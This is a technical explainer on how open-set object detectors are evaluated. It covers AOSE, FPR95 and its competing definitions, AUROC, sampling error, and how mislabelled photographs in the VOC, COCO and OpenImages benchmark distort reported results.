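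AOSE is 2.4 to 3.1 times as high on COCO-Open as on COCO-Mixed, with the same detectors and nearly the same images. The detectors probably made most of the additional errors on COCO-Mixed too, but these went uncounted because the objects were unlabelled. Older counts from sparsely labelled photographs are therefore likely to be too low.

CAT's 4,131 errors outnumber the 1,853 unseen objects, so the count must include multiple boxes on some objects, although Zhang and colleagues describe AOSE as a number of objects. NAN-SPOT's 308 errors can involve at most 308 unseen objects, or 17 percent of the 1,853. It is unclear from CAT's count whether it mislabelled most of the objects once or twice, or a smaller number of them many times.

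Zhang and colleagues propose NAN-SPOT, a method that uses the negative-aware norm (NAN), which is the sum of the absolute activations in a hidden layer divided by the number of active neurons. A small classifier combines NAN with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box to estimate whether the box contains an object of any kind. The classifier trains on a few hundred images in less than two minutes. The other four methods retrain the detector, which takes between 140 and 476 hours of processor time.

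NAN-SPOT's low AOSE probably comes mostly from an ordinary detector with a well-chosen confidence threshold, rather than from the norm. NAN-SPOT keeps the known label if the original detector's confidence is at least 0.25, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues chose on a separate set of images. Below that threshold, the estimate decides whether a box holds an unknown object or background, and neither outcome adds to AOSE. The estimate still has some influence because it selects the 100 boxes per image that enter the evaluation. But a second version of NAN-SPOT, with a small neural network in place of the random forest, had exactly the same AOSE on COCO-Open.

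Deformable DETR's confidence scores support this. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the scores of one group would have to move, on average, to match those of another. The distance was 0.126 between unseen objects and background, and 0.405 between unseen and known objects. The detector therefore tends to give unseen objects low confidence, much as it does background, and confidently mislabels a minority of them. Montoya and colleagues likewise found that detectors often ignore unseen objects.

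### Counts at a fixed confidence threshold

In *Open-set object detection*, Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on one benchmark, with VOC's categories as the known classes and test images from VOC and COCO. AOSE ranged from 3,712 for Han and colleagues' OpenDet to 44,224 for RandBox.

For six of the seven methods, more than half of the errors came from pictures that contain both known and unseen objects. OpenDet, for example, made 2,176 errors on these pictures and 1,536 on pictures with only unseen objects. A test like WR1 misses errors on pictures with both, because its COCO pictures contain no known objects and its VOC pictures have no labels for unseen ones.

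RandBox's AOSE is almost twelve times OpenDet's, but Ammar and colleagues warn against ranking detectors by AOSE because it uses a fixed confidence threshold, and such thresholds "can have different meanings for different detectors". One detector may give a confidence of 0.6 to boxes that another would give 0.4, even if both separate known objects from unseen ones equally well.

Take two invented detectors, A and B, where B's confidence is always the square of A's.

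| Object | Confidence from A | Confidence from B |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Known | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Known | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Unseen | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Unseen | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Unseen | 0.30 | 0.09 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A keeps all three known objects and mislabels two unseen ones. B mislabels only one but discards a known object. If the tester lowers B's threshold to 0.25, B's results match A's. Both detectors rank the six boxes in the same order, so the difference in AOSE at 0.5 comes entirely from the scale of their confidence scores.

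On COCO-Open, CAT's AOSE is 13 times that of NAN-SPOT, but its WI is only 1.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues measured WI at a recall of 0.8, so each detector had its own threshold. Much of the gap in AOSE therefore probably arises because CAT gives known labels to far more boxes, rather than because it is worse at telling unseen objects from known ones.

On LVIS, AOSE and WI rank the methods differently. CAT has the highest AOSE of the five methods but the best WI, while NAN-SPOT has the lowest AOSE but the second-worst WI. Zhang and colleagues caution that missing labels distort all results on LVIS, so these numbers are weak evidence about which method is better, but they are still a good reason not to rely on AOSE alone.

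Ammar and colleagues direct the same objection at WI. It applies fully to *OSAD*'s version, which uses a fixed confidence of 0.5, but much less to WI at a recall of 0.8, where all detectors find the same share of known objects. It still applies there in part, because a recall of 0.8 is only one operating point, and a detector that does well at that recall may do worse at a recall of 0.5.

Ammar and colleagues instead recommend metrics based on average precision, which cover the whole range of thresholds. The usual one treats "unknown" as a separate class. It is zero for a detector that finds every unseen object but gives each a known label, so they add a version that ignores labels and another that accepts a label from the same broader category, such as "airplane" for a helicopter. These metrics require testers to decide which unlabelled things count as objects, and researchers disagree about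 that. Montoya and colleagues keep the count but normalise it, which makes results from test sets of different sizes easier to compare. The normalised count still depends on the threshold, so to compare detectors fairly, testers have to set each one's threshold by a common rule, such as the share of known objects it must keep.

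## What FPR95 measures and how it is computed

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate". Known objects are the positive class, so a false positive is a detection on an image of unknown objects that the method accepts as known. A lower FPR95 is better.

The calculation needs a rejection score for each detection, which is higher the more likely the object is to be known. This may be the detector's own confidence or a number computed from its logits or features. Let s_1, …, s_N be the scores of the N detections on known-object images ("known detections") and u_1, …, u_M those of the M detections on unknown-object images ("unknown detections"). The acceptance threshold τ is the highest value for which at least 95 percent of the s_i are at or above τ. Then

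FPR95 = (number of u_j with u_j ≥ τ) / M.

FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike AOSE at a fixed confidence threshold, it does not change with their scale.

An ignored object has no score, so FPR95 cannot register it, as Montoya and colleagues point out.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector makes 20 known detections, with these scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.70, 0.64, 0.55, 0.30

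It also makes ten unknown detections:

0.97, 0.91, 0.85, 0.72, 0.60, 0.52, 0.44, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12

Since 95 percent of 20 is 19, the method may reject only one known detection, the one scored 0.30. The highest threshold that keeps the other 19 is 0.55. Five of the ten unknown scores are at or above 0.55, so FPR95 is 50 percent.

If the known score of 0.55 drops to 0.40, the threshold falls to 0.40, the unknown detections at 0.52 and 0.44 also pass, and FPR95 rises to 70 percent. The 18 highest known scores could all change without affecting FPR95, as long as they stayed at or above 0.55. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring known detections, which in real photographs are probably often small, blurred or half-hidden objects.

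The original scores give these results for other shares of known detections:

| Known detections kept | Acceptance threshold | Unknown detections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 80% |

Programs differ slightly in how they choose the threshold. In Du and colleagues' code for VOS, *metric_utils.py* picks the threshold that accepts the share of known detections nearest to 95 percent, even if that share falls short. The software library probly uses the first threshold that reaches 95 percent. With 39 known detections, the VOS code would accept 37 (94.9 percent) and probly would accept 38 (97.4 percent). The difference hardly matters with thousands of detections, unless many of them have exactly the same score. A threshold accepts or rejects tied detections together, so the share accepted might jump from 94 to 99 percent,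 in which case the VOS code would use 94 percent and probly would use 99 percent.

If known and unknown detections have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of the known detections also accepts about 95 percent of the unknown ones, so an uninformative score has an FPR95 of about 95 percent. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports almost exactly this figure for generative models whose scores did not separate valid from invalid data. An FPR95 of 50 percent is therefore much better than chance, although half of the unknown detections still pass. Du and colleagues measured 96.46 percent for the Mahalanobis distance, with a VOC detector and COCO photographs, which is slightly worse than chance.

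### ODIN and the choice of 95 percent

The definition of FPR95 comes from a paper on image classifiers, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017 preprint, ICLR 2018). In it, Liang, Li and Srikant introduced the method ODIN and measured its "FPR at 95% TPR", with known images as the positive class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines the metric in almost the same words.

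In their best-known result, Liang and colleagues used a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet photographs as the unknown images. Plain softmax confidence accepted 34.7 percent of the patches, and ODIN accepted 4.3 percent. Other combinations were harder. When a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on Tiny ImageNet photographs shrunk to size, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 82.2 to 44.3 percent.

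FPR95 is older than ODIN. *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017) calls it the standard metric for a different task, deciding whether two small image patches show the same point in a scene. In that task, a false positive is a pair of patches that a program wrongly matches.

The calculation also works with percentages other than 95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used 95 percent for images but 90 percent for text. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) notes that 95 percent is typical but that some researchers use 80. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single strict threshold allows clear comparisons between strong methods. This supports choosing a high percentage, but not 95 over 90 or 98. The right percentage for a system depends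 on how many correct detections it can tolerate losing, and losing one in 20 may already be too much for a pedestrian detector.

### How FPR95 differs from AUROC

AUROC compares every known detection with every unknown one and does not use a threshold. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. The known detection has the higher score in 153 of them, and two pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives 154/200, or 77 percent. Changing the known score of 0.55 to 0.40 lowers AUROC by only one percentage point, to 76 percent, but raises FPR95 by 20 points.

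AUROC and FPR95 can rank results in opposite orders. Liang and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, on images of random noise. Its softmax confidence had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 84.3 percent, but its FPR95 was 99.2 percent. On crops from photographs of scenes, AUROC was worse, at 80.3 percent, but FPR95 was much better, at 74.0 percent.

This can happen when unknown images have scores in a narrow band near the bottom of the known range. Suppose all noise images score 0.5, and 16 percent of known images score less than that. The other 84 percent of known images score higher than every noise image, so AUROC is 84 percent. But a threshold that rejects only 5 percent of known images must be below 0.5, so it accepts every noise image and FPR95 is 100 percent. By the same reasoning, AUROC can be almost 95 percent when FPR95 is 100 percent.

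A low FPR95 guarantees a fairly high AUROC. If FPR95 is 10 percent, then 90 percent of unknown detections score lower than at least 95 percent of known ones. AUROC is therefore at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent.

FPR95 and AUROC can also rank methods differently when applied to detectors. With the VOC detector and COCO photographs, ODIN's FPR95 was about 11 points better than that of softmax confidence, but Du and colleagues report a slightly worse AUROC for ODIN, 82.20 percent compared with 83.45 percent. ODIN is the better choice here for an engineer who has to keep about 95 percent of known detections, but FPR95 doesn't show which method is better for someone who can accept losing a quarter of them.

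Benchmarks for image classifiers often prioritize AUROC. *OpenOOD* (2022), for example, uses it as the main metric and also reports FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes AUROC as independent of any threshold, whereas FPR95 reflects performance at a single threshold. However, AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that no one would use, such as one that discards half of all correct detections.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to AUROC and FPR95 because they measure how much known and unknown scores overlap but not how far apart they are. A method whose known scores are all above 0.51 and whose unknown scores are all below 0.49 has a perfect AUROC and FPR95, although a small shift in the scores could ruin that result. They propose AUTC, a metric that averages both kinds of error over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In one simulated comparison, AUTC ranks a model with an FPR95 of 7.2 percent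 above one with 4.0 percent because the first model's scores are more clearly separated.

Unlike FPR95, AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend also reporting errors at a specific threshold.

### The reversed definition

Some papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity, with unknown objects as the positive class. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the method rejects 95 percent of unknown examples, and they report the share of known examples that it wrongly rejects. A lower value is still better, but it means fewer known objects wrongly rejected rather than fewer unknown objects wrongly accepted.

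In the worked example, rejecting at least 95 percent of the ten unknown detections means rejecting all ten, including the one that scores 0.97. The method must then reject every detection that scores 0.97 or less, which includes 18 of the 20 known ones. FPR95 is 90 percent by this definition and 50 percent by ODIN's.

Neither number can be calculated from the other, because they depend on different scores. ODIN's definition is sensitive to the lowest scores of known objects, and the reversed one to the highest scores of unknown objects. If the unknown object that scored 0.97 had scored 0.80, the reversed FPR95 would fall from 90 to 60 percent, while ODIN's would stay at 50 percent.

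The choice of definition can change which method looks best. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three models with the same AUROC, 84.68 percent:

| Simulated model | Unknown images accepted when 95% of known images pass | Known images rejected when 95% of unknown images fail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46.46% | 60.80% |
| 8 | 80.14% | 46.34% |
| 9 | 53.70% | 62.61% |

Model 8 is by far the worst by ODIN's definition and the best by the reversed one.

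In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that researchers cite each other's results but switch between the two definitions without saying so. They suggest the names FPR95_ID for ODIN's definition, which VOS also uses, and FPR95_OOD for the reversed one. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) keep known objects as the positive class and call Hendrycks and colleagues' metric FNR@95, for false negative rate.

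These suggestions have not ended the confusion. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, defines unknown images as the positive class but measures the false positive rate when 95 percent of known images are correctly classified. Taken literally, this definition would always give 5 percent, because the false positives would be the known images that the method rejects. The benchmark presumably uses ODIN's definition.

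Software also varies in which group it treats as positive. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* cites Liang and colleagues' paper for the metric but treats unknown examples as positive, whereas the paper treats known examples as positive. The library probly also treats unknown examples as positive. The VOS code can calculate either version, depending on which group of scores the user enters first, and a comment in the file describes the first group as outliers. Anyone comparing two published figures should therefore check which group counts as positive in each.

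### Known objects among the rejected detections

FPR95 does not measure what share of the rejected detections are known objects rejected by mistake, since this depends on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 known and 50 unknown detections, and its rejection method has an FPR95 of 47.5 percent, about what VOS achieved with VOC as known data and COCO photographs as unknown data. The method rejects 50 of the known detections (5 percent) and about 26 of the unknown ones (52.5 percent), so about two thirds of the detections it rejects are known objects.

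Even a perfect FPR95 would not solve this. With an FPR95 of zero, the method would reject all 50 unknown detections along with 50 known ones, so half of its rejections would still be wrong. If N is the number of known detections, M the number of unknown ones and F is FPR95 as a fraction, then

share of rejected boxes that are known = 0.05N / (0.05N + (1 − F)M).

With 1,000 detections of each kind and the same FPR95 of 47.5 percent, known objects would make up only 50 of 575 rejections, or about 9 percent. The method separates the two groups equally well in both cases.

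Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", which is the average of FPR95 and the 5 percent of known images rejected. This assumes equal numbers of known and unknown images, and at an FPR95 of 47.5 percent it comes to about 26 percent. With 1,000 known and 50 unknown detections, the method wrongly rejects 50 known objects and accepts about 24 unknown ones, an error rate of 7 percent. Accepting everything would cause only 50 mistakes, an error rate of less than 5 percent. The method keeps out about 26 unknown objects but loses 50 known ones, so it is worth using here only if accepting an unknown object does at least about twice as much harm as losing a known one.

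AUROC does not depend on the mix of known and unknown objects either. Becktor and colleagues consider this desirable, and it does make results from different test sets easier to compare. AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does depend on the mix. Hendrycks and colleagues measured it with one unknown example for every five known ones. An AUPR measured at that ratio is a poor guide to performance on a road where one detection in a thousand is of an unknown object, but at least the dependence is explicit.

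### Sampling error

FPR95 varies with the images in the test set. If the threshold were fixed and the M unknown detections were independent, the standard error of a measured FPR95 of F would be √(F(1 − F)/M). In the worked example, where F = 0.5 and M = 10, this is 16 percentage points. With F = 0.475 and M = 1,000, it is 1.6 points.

The threshold is itself an estimate, which adds to the error in FPR95. With 1,000 independent known detections, a threshold that keeps 95 percent of them would keep 95 percent of all similar detections, give or take about 0.7 points. The effect on FPR95 depends on how quickly lowering the threshold lets in unknown detections. In the worked example, going from 90 to 95 percent of known detections let in another 10 percent of unknown ones, or two points of unknown detections for each point of known ones. Going from 95 to 100 percent let in six points for each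 point. At those rates, an error of 0.7 points in the share of known detections kept would change FPR95 by between 1.4 and about 4 points.

Small test sets also make FPR95 too low on average. The 20 known scores in the example divide the number line into 21 intervals, and a new known detection is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the intervals are below the threshold of 0.55, so thresholds chosen this way reject an average of 2 in 21 new known detections, or 9.5 percent instead of 5. Such thresholds tend to be too high, so they accept too few unknown detections. With 1,000 known detections, the expected rejection rate is 5.1 percent and the bias almost disappears.

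Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, demonstrated this kind of variation with photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 known images into 53 sets of 10,000 and used each set to choose a threshold that should reject 10 percent of known images. They measured what percentage of the remaining images each threshold rejected. The results varied around 10 percent and closely followed the Beta distribution predicted in theory, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points for sets of this size. With sets of 100 images, the standard deviation would be about ten times as large.

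Novello and colleagues propose corrected versions of FPR95 and AUROC that are deliberately pessimistic, so that with high probability a method's true performance is at least as good as reported. The corrections are intended for certifying safety-critical systems, where overestimating a method is worse than underestimating it.

These calculations assume independent detections, but detections from one photograph are correlated. If a picture shows a herd of zebras, the detector may mislabel ten of them in the same way and with similar scores. The effective number of detections is then smaller than the number of boxes, so the true error is larger than the formula gives. But when researchers compare two methods on the same boxes, part of the sampling error affects both equally, so the difference between their FPR95 figures can be more reliable than either figure alone.

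Retraining the detector also changes the result. Du and colleagues trained VOS three times and report an FPR95 of 47.53 percent on COCO photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. With a different backbone, it was 47.77 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The 0.24-point gap between the backbones is much smaller than either standard deviation, so it isn't meaningful. Their table has no standard deviations for the other methods, so small differences between VOS and them are also hard to interpret.

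### Thresholds and settings chosen with test data

Researchers calculate the threshold for a published FPR95 from the known detections in the test set. An engineer has to fix the threshold before the detector goes into use, and the photographs may change afterwards. If a threshold that keeps 95 percent of known detections on clear days keeps only 88 percent in fog, the published FPR95 does not describe how the system performs in fog.

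Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise researchers for fitting the threshold separately to each set of unknown images, since nobody knows in advance which unknown objects a system will meet. This objection is strong against the reversed definition, where the threshold depends on the unknown images, but weaker against ODIN's, where it depends only on the known ones. Under ODIN's definition, a VOC detector has the same threshold for COCO and OpenImages photographs if the rejection score stays the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on known data, or on a separate collection of unknown images, and then using it for every test.

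The score can also be fitted to the unknown images. ODIN has two settings, the temperature and the size of the change it makes to the image. For each set of unknown images, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and used them to test all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 sizes. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images. The 4.3 percent therefore comes from a method already adjusted to the same kind of unknown image. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of unknown images for tuning made little difference, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who did not adjust their method to each test set, considered their own results not directly comparable with ODIN's.

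Tajwar and colleagues compared methods without such adjustment on 16 combinations of known and unknown image collections. ODIN had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on 14, so tuning does not explain all of its advantage. But no method was best on all 16. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 combinations when the classifiers were trained on all of their images, but on only three when they were trained on a tenth of them. A ranking of methods from one pair of datasets may therefore not hold for another, however large the test set is.

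### Decisions that change with the reference data

Many rejection methods also depend on a reference set, a collection of known examples from which they calculate class averages or distances. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) investigated how much a different reference set would change the decision on an individual image. They drew 200 new reference sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and recalculated each image's score with each set. They call the standard deviation of an image's 200 scores its "verdict instability".

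For a score based on the distance to the nearest class average, they derive an approximate formula. The main part of the instability is

T = σ/√n,

where n is the number of reference examples in the nearest class and σ is their spread in the direction of the new image. If the image's score is a distance d from the threshold, the probability that a new reference set would reverse the decision is about Φ(−d/T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

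Suppose σ is 2 and d is 0.05. With 400 reference examples, T is 0.1 and the decision has a 31 percent chance of changing. With 1,600 examples, T is 0.05 and the chance falls to 16 percent. An image far from the threshold would almost always get the same decision.

The full formula has a second term for the distance from the average of all classes. It fitted the measured instability well on four image collections, with squared correlations between 0.82 and 0.97. One collection contains photographs of skin lesions, with 80 to 4,693 reference examples per class. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, the squared correlation on these photographs fell from 0.92 to 0.28. Decisions that involve rare classes are therefore less stable, other things being equal.

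FPR95 may not reveal this instability. If a new reference set makes a method accept 30 unknown images it had rejected and reject 30 it had accepted, FPR95 stays the same although 60 decisions have changed.

For nine of the 11 scores that Lee and Kang tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the images scored as least familiar tended to have the most stable decisions. An engineer who sends the least familiar images for human review, assuming their decisions are the least stable, may therefore pick the wrong ones. Stable decisions can still be wrong, because a method may accept the same moose as a pedestrian with every reference set. Lee and Kang tested whole images, so the size of the effect for a detector's boxes remains to be measured.

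## The VOC, COCO and OpenImages benchmark and its labelling errors

Most published FPR95 figures for object detectors come from one test, which Du and colleagues released in 2022 with VOS, their method for training detectors. Three years later, Montoya and colleagues knew of no other benchmark for this task. The test uses photographs that should contain no known objects, but later inspections found people, dining tables and cars in some of them.

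### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has one version for detectors trained on VOC and another for detectors trained on BDD100K's driving images. In each version, the detector runs on the validation part of the dataset it was trained on (the known set) and on two unknown sets that Du and colleagues selected from COCO and OpenImages.

| Images | VOC version | Driving version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 16,551 | 69,853 |
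| Known set | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| Unknown set from COCO | 930 | 1,880 |
| Unknown set from OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,761 |

The COCO sets differ because the class lists differ. A photograph of a cat on a sofa can be in the unknown set for the driving version but not in the one for VOC, because VOC includes both categories.

The paper and the instructions that Du, Wang and colleagues published with their code describe the same procedure:

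1. Train a detector on the known classes, or download one of the released models.
2. Run it on the known set. At the end of this run, the program displays a detection threshold.
3. Run the same detector on one of the unknown sets.
4. Enter the detection threshold into a separate program that calculates the metrics. Only boxes with a confidence above this threshold count.
5. Treat every remaining box from the known set as a known detection and every remaining box from the unknown set as an unknown detection.
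6. Calculate FPR95, with the acceptance threshold set to keep 95 percent of the known detections.

Montoya and colleagues describe the detection threshold as the one that gives the highest mAP on the known set. Taken literally, this would be a threshold of zero, because adding less confident boxes can extend the precision-recall curve but cannot reduce the area under it. According to Du and colleagues' instructions, the rule comes from ProbDet, an earlier program they based their code on. The rule presumably balances precision against recall.

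The procedure classifies each box by which set its photograph belongs to, without comparing the box with the labelled objects in the photograph. If a VOC detector labels a dog as a cat, or a patch of carpet as a sheep, the box still counts as a known detection because the photograph is in the known set. A method is therefore penalised for rejecting the carpet box. In the unknown set, a box on a bare wall counts in the same way as a box on a giraffe. FPR95 on this benchmark measures how well a method separates boxes from two collections of photographs, which is not quite the same as separating known objects from unseen ones.

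Two detectors tested on the same photographs may also be scored on different numbers of boxes. Du and colleagues report that VOS training increased the number of boxes on unknown images by 25 percent for the driving detector. Suppose an ordinary detector makes 1,000 boxes on the COCO photographs and the VOS detector 1,250. With the energy score, the ordinary detector has an FPR95 of 60.06 percent and accepts about 601 boxes. VOS, at 44.27 percent, accepts about 553. Its FPR95 is about a quarter lower, but it accepts only 8 percent fewer boxes. These counts are approximate because the 25 percent may not apply exactly to the COCO photographs, but FPR95 alone clearly overstates the reduction in accepted errors.

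It is slightly unclear whether the unknown sets were used only for testing. The instructions published with the code describe the OpenImages photographs as splits used "for hyperparameter tuning", which would mean that Du and colleagues tuned VOS on some of its test data. But the paper suggests otherwise, since its analysis of the hyperparameters used VOC photographs with added speckle noise as the unknown images, and a footnote distinguishes these from the test sets. The wording in the instructions may be careless.

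### People and dining tables in the unknown sets

The benchmark assumes that no photograph in an unknown set contains an object of a known class, even in the background. If that is true, any box a detector draws on these photographs is an error, and testers don't need to check what it contains. Du and colleagues write that they checked the photographs by hand to make sure of this.

Montoya and colleagues rechecked the photographs. They first removed those whose labels showed an overlap with the known classes, then looked through the rest one by one for unlabelled known objects. They found 106 photographs with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and four with other known objects. Some photographs show both a person and a table, so at most 252 of the VOC version's 2,691 unknown photographs, or about 9 percent, contain known objects.

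Many of these photographs could get past a check based on category names because the datasets were labelled differently. OpenImages has labels such as "human nose", "human beard" and "houseplant", which do not match VOC's "person" and "potted plant". In pictures of meals, annotators often labelled the forks, glasses and pizza but not the table underneath. Name differences do not explain every case, since the overlaps also include objects labelled simply "boat" and "cat".

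Deciding whether some of these photographs break the rule takes judgement. Montoya and colleagues list forks and spoons as overlapping with "dining table", but also list them among unseen objects that merely resemble that class, presumably depending on whether a table is visible. Photographs of a hand also require judgement. A detector that labels the hand as a person has not made the kind of mistake the benchmark is meant to measure, so excluding such photographs seems right even if someone could argue that a hand is not a person.

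The driving version has fewer overlaps because its class list contains no tables, plants or cats. Montoya and colleagues removed photographs from its unknown sets only if they contained people, and added none. Judging by their final counts, they removed 7 of the 1,880 COCO photographs and 66 of the 1,761 OpenImages photographs.

### An automated audit of the OpenImages photographs

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, estimated how many of the objects detected in the OpenImages photographs were really known. They searched for known objects using a detector trained on more than 500 OpenImages categories, and found 220 in 104 photographs (5.6 percent of the photographs in the set).

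These objects made up 12.75 percent of all objects the VOC detector found in the set, and 13.77 percent of those the driving detector found. Both shares are more than twice the share of photographs, probably because detectors find known objects much more readily than unseen ones. The detectors draw no boxes on many of the photographs without known objects.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026) put the share at up to 13 percent in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, the journal version of this work. This figure is rounded and is for OpenImages, so applying it to COCO would require a separate check.

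The detector used in the audit to find known objects can also miss some and misclassify unseen objects as known ones. The audited set contained 1,852 photographs, whereas Du and colleagues list 1,761, so the two versions may differ. The study by He and colleagues uses the same 220 objects for both class lists, although a houseplant is a known object only for the VOC detector. One of their examples shows a car, which is on both lists, but Montoya and colleagues do not list cars among the overlaps they found. Either inspection may therefore have missed some known objects.

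He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the benchmark's data. A "Type 1" error is a known object in the unknown set, such as the car. A "Type 2" error is an unlabelled unseen object in the known set, such as a camel in a VOC photograph. Both tend to make FPR95 too high.

A lemma quantifies the effect of known objects in the unknown set. If a photograph contains n known objects and the detector finds each one with probability α, these objects add an average of αn false positives. In a photograph with four cars, a detector that finds 80 percent of cars would add 3.2 false positives on average, and one that finds 95 percent would add 3.8, so the better detector receives the larger penalty.

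The lemma leaves out the rejection method, although it is meant to cover both the detector and the method. A box counts as a false positive only if the method accepts it, so if the method accepts a fraction a of known boxes, the expected number of false positives is aαn. With a = 0.95, the four cars in the first example would give 3.04 false positives instead of 3.2. The correction is small here, but it becomes important when a method rejects many of the misplaced known objects.

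### How much contamination changes FPR95

Let c be the share of boxes on the unknown set that really contain known objects, a the share of those boxes that the method accepts, and F the share of the other boxes that it accepts. The benchmark then reports

FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × F.

Suppose an unknown set produces 1,000 boxes, 130 of which contain known objects. A perfect method would reject the other 870. If it accepts 95 percent of known objects in this set too, it accepts 123.5 of the 130 on average. Its reported FPR95 is then 12.4 percent instead of zero.

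Under the same assumptions, a reported FPR95 of 47.5 percent means 475 accepted boxes. About 123.5 of these contain known objects, which leaves 351.5 real errors among 870 boxes, or a corrected FPR95 of about 40 percent. The next table gives the reported value for other levels of performance.

| True FPR95 | Reported FPR95 with 13% known objects |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 29.8% |
| 40% | 47.2% |
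| 60% | 64.6% |
| 80% | 82.0% |

Contamination raises the measured FPR95 more for better methods. It adds 12.4 points for a perfect method but only two points for a method whose true FPR95 is 80 percent.

This example combines VOS's 47.5 percent on COCO with the 13 percent from OpenImages, so it does not correct VOS's COCO result. On OpenImages, with VOC as known data, Du and colleagues report 51.33 percent for VOS and 58.69 percent for the energy score with ordinary training. If 12.75 percent of the boxes contained known objects, the corrected values would be about 45.0 and 53.4 percent. These are rough estimates because He and colleagues worked mainly with YOLO detectors, which may find a different mix of objects than Faster R-CNN.

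This correction widens the gap between the two methods from 7.4 to 8.4 points but doesn't change their order. It would preserve the order of any number of methods if c and a were equal for all of them. Methods that only add a score to the output of the same detector have equal c because their boxes are identical. VOS changes the detector itself, so c could differ. The value of a could differ in either case, and a method that tends to reject hands would gain an unfair advantage when the unknown set contains many hands.

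He and colleagues also measured the effect directly by calculating FPR95 with and without the photographs that contained known objects. Including these photographs raised FPR95 by 9.85 points for VOC and 5.58 points for the driving data. The formula gives the expected rise as c × (a − F). If a is 95 percent, the rise for the driving data fits a true FPR95 of about 54 percent, which is realistic.

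The rise for VOC is harder to explain. The formula gives a rise that large only if the true FPR95 is about 18 percent, but the best of the seven rejection methods that He and colleagues compare on VOC and OpenImages had an FPR95 of 53 percent, for which the formula gives a rise of about six points. The difference is probably because they removed whole photographs, which would also have removed boxes on unseen objects next to the known ones. If methods accepted many of those boxes too, FPR95 would have fallen further. The 9.85 points may therefore include more than the effect of mislabelled boxes.

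### Unseen objects in the known set

Unseen objects in the known set raise FPR95 by lowering the acceptance threshold. Suppose a VOC detector labels a camel as a horse, and a rejection method gives this box a low score. Rejecting the box is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a known detection, so rejecting it uses up part of the 5 percent of known detections that the method is allowed to reject. The threshold must then be lower than it would be without the camel, which lets through more boxes from the unknown set.

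He and colleagues explain this with a method that measures how far each box's feature vector lies from the average of all the vectors in the known set. The method accepts every box within a certain distance of that average, which amounts to drawing a circle around it. The circle starts large enough to contain every box from the known set and shrinks until 5 percent of them are outside. If some of the boxes outside are camels, the circle reaches the 5 percent limit sooner and stays larger than it should be, so it also contains more of the boxes from the unknown set.

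Checking every box by hand would have been impractical, so He and colleagues again used a trained detector to estimate how common such objects are:

| Known set | Known objects | Unseen objects | Photographs with an unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 12,648 | 746 | 430 of 4,952 |
| BDD100K | 185,945 | 8,129 | 1,652 of 10,000 |

Suppose each of these objects produced one box. The VOC set would have 13,394 boxes, and a method could reject about 670 of them. A perfect method would score all 746 unseen objects below every known object, so all the boxes it rejected would be unseen objects. It would still accept the other 76, about 10 percent, even though it could have rejected them too without losing a known object. If the objects in the unknown set had similar scores, its FPR95 would also be about 10 percent.

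The effect is smaller for a less accurate method. If it rejected only half of the unseen objects in the VOC set, they would account for 373 of the 670 permitted rejections. The other 297 would be known objects, so the benchmark would measure the method at a threshold that keeps 97.7 percent of known objects instead of 95 percent.

In the driving set, the unseen objects would make up 4.2 percent of the boxes. To reject 5 percent of the boxes, a perfect method would have to reject all the unseen objects and about 1,575 known ones, which would leave 99.2 percent of the known objects.

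These calculations probably overstate the effect, because ignored objects do not affect the threshold, and detectors ignore many unseen objects, perhaps especially those of a kind that often appeared unlabelled in training. On the other hand, the audit could only find objects that the auditing detector recognised.

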